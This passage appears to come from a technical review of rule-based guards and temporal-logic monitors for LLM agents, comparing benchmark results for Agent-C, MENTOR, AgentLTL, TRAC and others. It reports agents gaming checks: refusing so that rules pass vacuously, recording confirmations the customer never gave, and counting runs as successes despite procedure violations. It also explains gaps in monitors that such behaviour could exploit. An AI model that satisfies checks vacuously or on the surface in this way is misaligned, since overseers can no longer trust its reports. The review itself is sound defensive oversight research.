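DynaGuard roughly doubled conformance but cut success by more than half in retail, because it also rejected many calls the agent needed. Agent-C more than doubled success in both domains, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks.

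### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each task, independently from run to run, would score only 33%. Their main comparison uses MANTRA, a benchmark of procedural tasks that includes adapted versions of the retail and airline tasks. It also covers Progent, in which a language model writes rules about the permitted arguments of each tool and may change them during the run. Gemma 4 achieved these five-out-of-five rates:

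| Guard on Gemma 4 | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 57% | 25% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 72% | 40% |

The standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points. The 40% for retail is also uncertain because two other tables in the paper give 25% for the same agent, shield and labeler. MENTOR also scored lower than AgentSpec in one comparison, reaching 70% against 77% on 43 Operations tasks with the larger model Qwen3.6.

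Among commercial models, the prompt shield raised GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77% on Operations and from 21% to 40% on retail. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 64% to 72% on Operations and from 23% to 26% on retail.

The other guards failed in different ways. In 20 runs of a task where the user wanted business class without an urgent reason, AgentSpec blocked the business booking in 13 but did not suggest an alternative, and five runs booked no flight. Progent's rules checked only that the class was economy, business or first, so they allowed the booking. DynaGuard's verdicts varied from run to run. In an airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the user's confirmation.

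No experiment compares MENTOR with Agent-C directly. Anand and colleagues write that they left Agent-C out because its code had not been released, although Kamath and colleagues link to it. The published scores are not comparable because they measure different things. Agent-C's 100% is the share of runs that break no rule, whereas a task counts towards MENTOR's figures only if the agent finishes it five times in a row. The set-ups also differ, since Agent-C's agents talk to a simulated customer and MENTOR is not designed for conversations with people.

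### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run can still comply with the policy and the solver accepts the next call, the run can still comply after that call. This guarantee depends on the same conditions as any gate that prevents violations, and also requires that no other process changes the tools' data. Testing such a gate against the rules it enforces mainly shows that the software works. The reported 0% harm rate adds little, because a run counts as harmful only if it also breaks the policy.

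A rule can be weaker than the policy it translates. The store's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an *existing* gift card. Agent-C's formula accepts the original method or any payment ID that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation.

The policy also requires the customer to confirm certain changes. Kamath and colleagues represent this with a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record a confirmation. The rules require this call before the change. A run therefore satisfies this rule if the agent records a confirmation first, whether or not the customer gave one.

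Other violations break requirements that the written rules do not cover. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from customer-service tasks, and ContrAgent's rules caught 75.1% of them. Correcting every error in the most influential proposition raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that nearly all the missed runs were violations of this kind.

Anand and colleagues found that the program that scores runs in SOP-Bench, another collection of procedural tasks, ignores the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-registration runs it counted as successful for Qwen3 without a guard, the agent had registered a patient with data that did not match its own lookups.

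### Translating manuals into rules

Most of Agent-C's rules are handwritten. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text, a list of the tools and an example. Qwen3-8B scored 100% conformance and 42.1% success with these rules, the same as with the handwritten ones.

The two sets of rules were not equivalent. The hand-written rule for reading a customer's details requires an earlier lookup that returned *that customer's* ID. Sonnet's version requires only that some lookup succeeded, so an agent could identify one customer and read another's details. Sonnet also added six conditions joined by "or". Each holds automatically in a run that never calls the tool it mentions, so together they exclude almost nothing. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct, but they tested Sonnet's rules only on ordinary tasks, where customers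 have little reason to ask for other people's data.

MENTOR automates the translation with three language-model agents. A translator writes the formulas, and an evaluator creates test runs and labels each one as compliant or not. A conventional program compares the formulas' results with the labels. The translator can revise a formula or contest a label, and an orchestrator settles the remaining disputes by consulting the manual. The process stops when all the results match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues stress that agreement is evidence that the formulas are correct but does not prove it. The translator and the evaluator could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and no test run would reveal the mistake.

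Anand and colleagues measured how agents performed when different models wrote the formulas, but did not count errors in the formulas themselves. On Operations, Qwen3 succeeded in three out of three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas, 68% when GPT-5.5 did, and 34% when a Claude Sonnet model did. They conclude that the translation needs a strong model. Their retail results support this less clearly, because the Sonnet model's formulas gave 46% and those of the other two gave 39%.

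Correct formulas can still fail if the labeler mislabels a request. On a set of tasks about treating patients, Qwen3 succeeded three times out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With any of five open-weight models as the labeler and no special training, that rate was at most 7%, below the 33% of tasks on which Qwen3 had succeeded five times out of five without a gate. With a four-billion-parameter labeler trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the three-out-of-three rate was 68%.

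## Scoring agents on procedure with AgentLTL

Agent-C and MENTOR use rules to decide whether a call may run. *AgentLTL*, by Laïla Elkoussy and Julien Perez, also uses rules to measure agents. It uses one set of rules per task to score finished runs from 0 to 1, block calls during a run, and reward a model in training. A program computes the score from the trace, so no language model has to judge the run.

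### A weighted score

A procedure is a set of rules, each with a positive weight. If V is the set of rules that a run violates, its compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the rules in V) / (total weight of all the rules)

The rules belong to six layers, and every rule in a layer has the same weight:

| Layer | What a rule requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | at a choice, the agent calls the right tool and never the wrong one | 2.0 |
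| 2. Given arguments | a call uses a value stated in the task | 1.5 |
| 3. Full sequence | all required calls occur in order, possibly with others in between | 4.0 |
| 4. Pairs | one particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| 5. Counts | the agent calls a tool exactly n times, or never | 3.0 |
| 6. Exact arguments | all of a call's arguments match, including computed ones | 1.0 |

Layer 6 has the lowest weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes every later argument wrong. If Layer 6 counted for more, an agent that otherwise followed the procedure could score close to zero.

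Suppose the operations agent has to search a table for expired records, get approval, and delete those records in one call. With one rule per layer, the weights add up to 14.5.

| Run | Violated layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| search, approve, delete | none | 1.00 |
| search, approve, delete the wrong records | 6 | 0.93 |
| search, approve, delete, same deletion again | 5 | 0.79 |
| search, delete, approve | 3 and 4 | 0.52 |

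Deleting the wrong records scores higher than harmlessly repeating a deletion. The late approval loses the most points, partly because two layers penalise the same mistake. The author chooses the weights in the formula, and different weights could reverse this ranking.

An average score cannot reflect that a single violation makes a run unacceptable. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) therefore disqualify a run for certain violations. They found that 27–78% of the runs reported as successes on τ-bench had violated procedure. A company could combine the two approaches by failing any run with an unapproved deletion and scoring the rest.

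### Values from the trace and rules on a prefix

Some rules apply to values that are unknown before the run, such as "the agent passes every number on the list to tool_b". AgentLTL extracts these values from the trace and makes a copy of the rule for each one. If the list contains 8, 2 and 46, the rule becomes

CalledWith(tool_b, 8) ∧ CalledWith(tool_b, 2) ∧ CalledWith(tool_b, 46)

As with the Android monitor's rules about apps, nested quantifiers multiply the work.

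According to the formal definitions, predicates such as Called(cite) refer to the whole trace, whatever the current position, so applying temporal operators to them does not impose an order. For example, G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) is true even if the agent cites a source first and searches afterwards. A constraint that requires an order has to use a predicate such as Before, or a custom function that receives the position. Before compares only the first call to each tool, so one early approval covers every later deletion, as in R1.

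During a run, the gate checks only the rules that a prefix can definitively violate, such as bans on a tool, limits on the number of calls, and deadlines measured in steps. Rules that require a call to happen at some point are checked when the run ends.

### Seven models under three settings

Elkoussy and Perez built a benchmark from twelve templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools have neutral names such as tool_a and do fixed integer arithmetic. For each task, a Python program carries out the procedure to produce the correct answer and a reference run of 2 to 50 calls. The rules come from that run.

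Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, called block-and-warn, the gate blocked a violating call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no gate | Block-and-warn | Termination | Correct answers, no gate | Block-and-warn | Termination |
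|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

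Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved. The other five gave fewer correct answers than without a gate, so the results don't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures.

The AgentLTL paper also describes termination as the worst setting for four models, but its table shows the lowest compliance under termination for only three of them (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest without a gate, by 0.004. Termination reduced correct answers for all seven models. A run that ends early can't recover from its mistakes, and every required call it has not yet made counts as a violation, so the score under termination depends partly on how early the run stopped.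 For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of branching rules satisfied fell from 65% to 21%.

The gate's recorded interventions are hard to reconcile with the layers' definitions. Layers 2 and 3 account for about 92% of them, although no prefix can violate those layers' rules as defined, because the agent could still make the right call or restart the sequence. Layer 4, whose rules a prefix can violate, accounts for none. The software probably uses stricter checks during a run, perhaps by comparing each call with the next one in the reference run. If so, the gate determines nearly the whole run, which would explain much of the gain in compliance.

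### Correct answers from runs in the wrong order

Without a gate, every model did worst on the full-sequence layer, satisfying its rules in 11–69% of cases, compared with 86–98% for the rules about counts. The models mostly made the right number of calls but in the wrong order. A sequence rule is also strict, since one misplaced call among fifty violates it. Elkoussy and Perez found that models often sent several calls in one step when the procedure required them one after another.

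In this benchmark, calling tools in the wrong order is often harmless. The tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so an agent that processes 46 before 8 can still compute the right total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but satisfied only 15% of the sequence rules. Order matters much more when one call authorizes another, as with approvals.

Elkoussy and Perez suggest another cause, that models answer from memory when following the procedure becomes laborious. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment with 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 public Python projects. Three models could list directories and read files. A *grounding* rule required every file path, function and other identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had read:

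∀e ∈ names(answer): e ∈ names(files read)

Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. This doesn't prove that it relied on memory, because it may have found the path in a directory listing, which doesn't count as evidence under the rule, and a single unsupported name in a long answer violates the rule.

The results by project popularity are even weaker evidence, because the main text of *AgentLTL* contradicts its detailed results. The main text reports that correct answers fall from 52% to 24% as projects become less popular, which would fit recall from training data. The detailed results give 52% for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular.

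### Rules that a refusal satisfies

A second prompt told the models to use only what they had read and otherwise to reply that they didn't know. More answers then satisfied the grounding rule, but mostly because the models refused. Refusals made up 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers and 71% of Gemma-4-31B's. A refusal names no file or function for the rule to check, so it passes automatically, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Under either prompt, at most about 4% of any model's answers were both correct and grounded.

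An agent can satisfy any rule of the form "for every" or "if … then" by never triggering it. An agent that never deletes anything obeys R1 and R2, and a score based only on such rules would reward it for doing nothing. One remedy is to add a rule that requires the useful action, as MENTOR does with its duty to book. Another is to report how often each rule applied, so that readers can recognise a perfect score based on refusals.

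The layered rules avoid this problem because most of them require particular calls. A `Before` rule, for example, is false if either call is missing. But the rules also depend on the reference run, so an extra harmless lookup can violate an exact count.

### Training on the score

Since the score gives partial credit, it can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training favours its better attempts. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, on 300 simplified tasks with 16 attempts each. Compliance made up half of the reward, while a correct answer and similarity to the reference run made up a quarter each.

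| Test set | Correct answers before | After | Compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, 360 runs | 13% | 57% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Two patterns left out of training, 39 tasks | 8% | 46% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names, 39 tasks | 23% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model often kept calling tools without making progress. The gains with new tool names suggest that the model learned more than which names to call in which order. Elkoussy and Perez give most weight to a template that resembles nothing in the training data, where correct answers rose from 13% to 47%, but this result comes from a single template with 30 runs.

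Because the reward mixes three signals, the result doesn't show how much the temporal rules contributed. Training also worsened performance on a small task with nested loops, where correct answers fell from six of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the success before training to short runs that satisfied the rules almost vacuously, but that wouldn't explain six correct answers. They trained only this model, and only on synthetic tools that never fail or return ambiguous results, so it remains unclear whether the method works for larger models or real software.

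### Partial assertions in regression tests

A full reference run suits a benchmark whose prompt spells out every step, but many real tasks can be done in several acceptable ways. Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, argues that even a complete state machine often specifies too much, and instead writes short assertions about parts of the run. Developers rerun these assertions as regression tests after changing a prompt or model, to check whether anything has stopped working.

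Sheffler's Python package, Oroboro, borrows its notation from tools for testing circuit designs. The demonstration uses a tutorial system from Google with one agent each for weather, greetings and farewells. One assertion is

xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather

It means that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next event must be a greeting and the one after that must be a transfer back. Two similar assertions cover farewells and the weather agent, and nothing else is constrained. Like any rule that uses "next", these assertions can break when a new kind of event is added to the log.

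Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents produced no violations, but three of ten runs failed when a small Llama 3.2 model served as the greeting and farewell agents. In the failure Sheffler describes, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. Oroboro reported two failures for this one mistake because no greeting followed the second transfer to the greeting agent. The agent also told the user that it had no access to current weather, although another agent did, and assertions about the order of calls cannot catch this kind of false statement.

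Ten runs are too few to measure reliability, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time still passes all ten about 6% of the time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore treats a regression as a fall in the pass rate by more than a chosen margin. Its test returns "pass", "fail" or, if more runs are needed, "inconclusive". Detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. An assertion like Sheffler's can supply the result of each run, and the statistical test then applies to the whole set of results.

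### Auditing logs written in ordinary language

AgentLTL and Oroboro rely on tool calls that software can recognise directly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) proposes TRAC, a method for companies and outside auditors to check systems whose logs are partly free text. A language model labels each step with the propositions that hold, and formula progression then determines whether the sequence breaks a rule. TRAC works during a run or on a stored log. An audit repeats the same computation for every prefix of the sequence, so it also shows where the violation happened.

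TRAC's final verdicts are provably correct if the labels are perfect. The labels were 87–99% accurate in two text-based test environments but only 77–79% accurate in a logistics one. Even so, TRAC with a small model as the labeler matched or beat much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that read the log and judged for themselves whether the rules were followed. Giving the larger models perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about the order of events.

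Part of TRAC's lead may come from how the experiment defined a violation. TRAC restarts a rule after each final verdict so that it can count repeated violations. Under "load this package at most once", it flags the second loading and then restarts the rule, so it treats the third loading as the first. The experiment's correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels, but the judges were instructed to treat every earlier action as done. A judge that followed this instruction and flagged the third loading would be marked wrong.

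The published algorithm also restarts a rule after a *satisfied* verdict, which can erase history that the rule still needs. Under R1, the restart discards the approval, so the monitor reports the approved deletion as a violation. The past-time form of R1 avoids this if the monitor keeps its history.

A second experiment by Alamdari and colleagues avoids the problem of restarts, because the judges only had to decide whether a complete artificial trace satisfied a formula. For "A happens, and B happens later", smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated the two events. The strongest models handled this formula, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the formula had 16 alternative sequences, whereas distance does not affect a compiled monitor's accuracy.

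### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements can't be checked on a single trace, however good the labels are. Suppose an agent is allowed to send a status message at either 9:00 or 9:05. If the time it sends the message depends on whether a confidential record exists, anyone who knows the pattern can tell whether the record exists. Each run looks harmless on its own, so detecting the leak requires comparing runs.

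Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, study rules of this kind, which they call hyperproperties. LTL cannot express them because an LTL rule sorts individual traces into allowed and forbidden ones. If two runs each obey the rule on their own, they also obey it together. The requirement "all runs agree on q" behaves differently, since any single run satisfies it but two runs with different values of q do not. Finkbeiner and colleagues write it in HyperLTL, which adds variables for whole traces:

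∀π ∀π′ G(q_π ↔ q_π′)

A monitor for this rule can store the first trace and compare every later one with it. A rule that requires runs to agree on q only when they agree on p needs more memory, because the monitor must store the values of q for every pattern of p that has occurred. Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that …" are mostly unmonitorable when the number of runs has no limit, because the matching run may still come. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, for instance by running the agent twice with different confidential data.

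The classic requirement of this kind is noninterference. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines it as the requirement that any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to an outside observer. Dongol considers this too strict for useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, so its replies depend on private data by design. Noninterference is also hard to test in agents because a language model can behave differently in two runs with identical inputs. A difference between two runs therefore does not prove a leak, and a tester would need many runs with each version of the secret.
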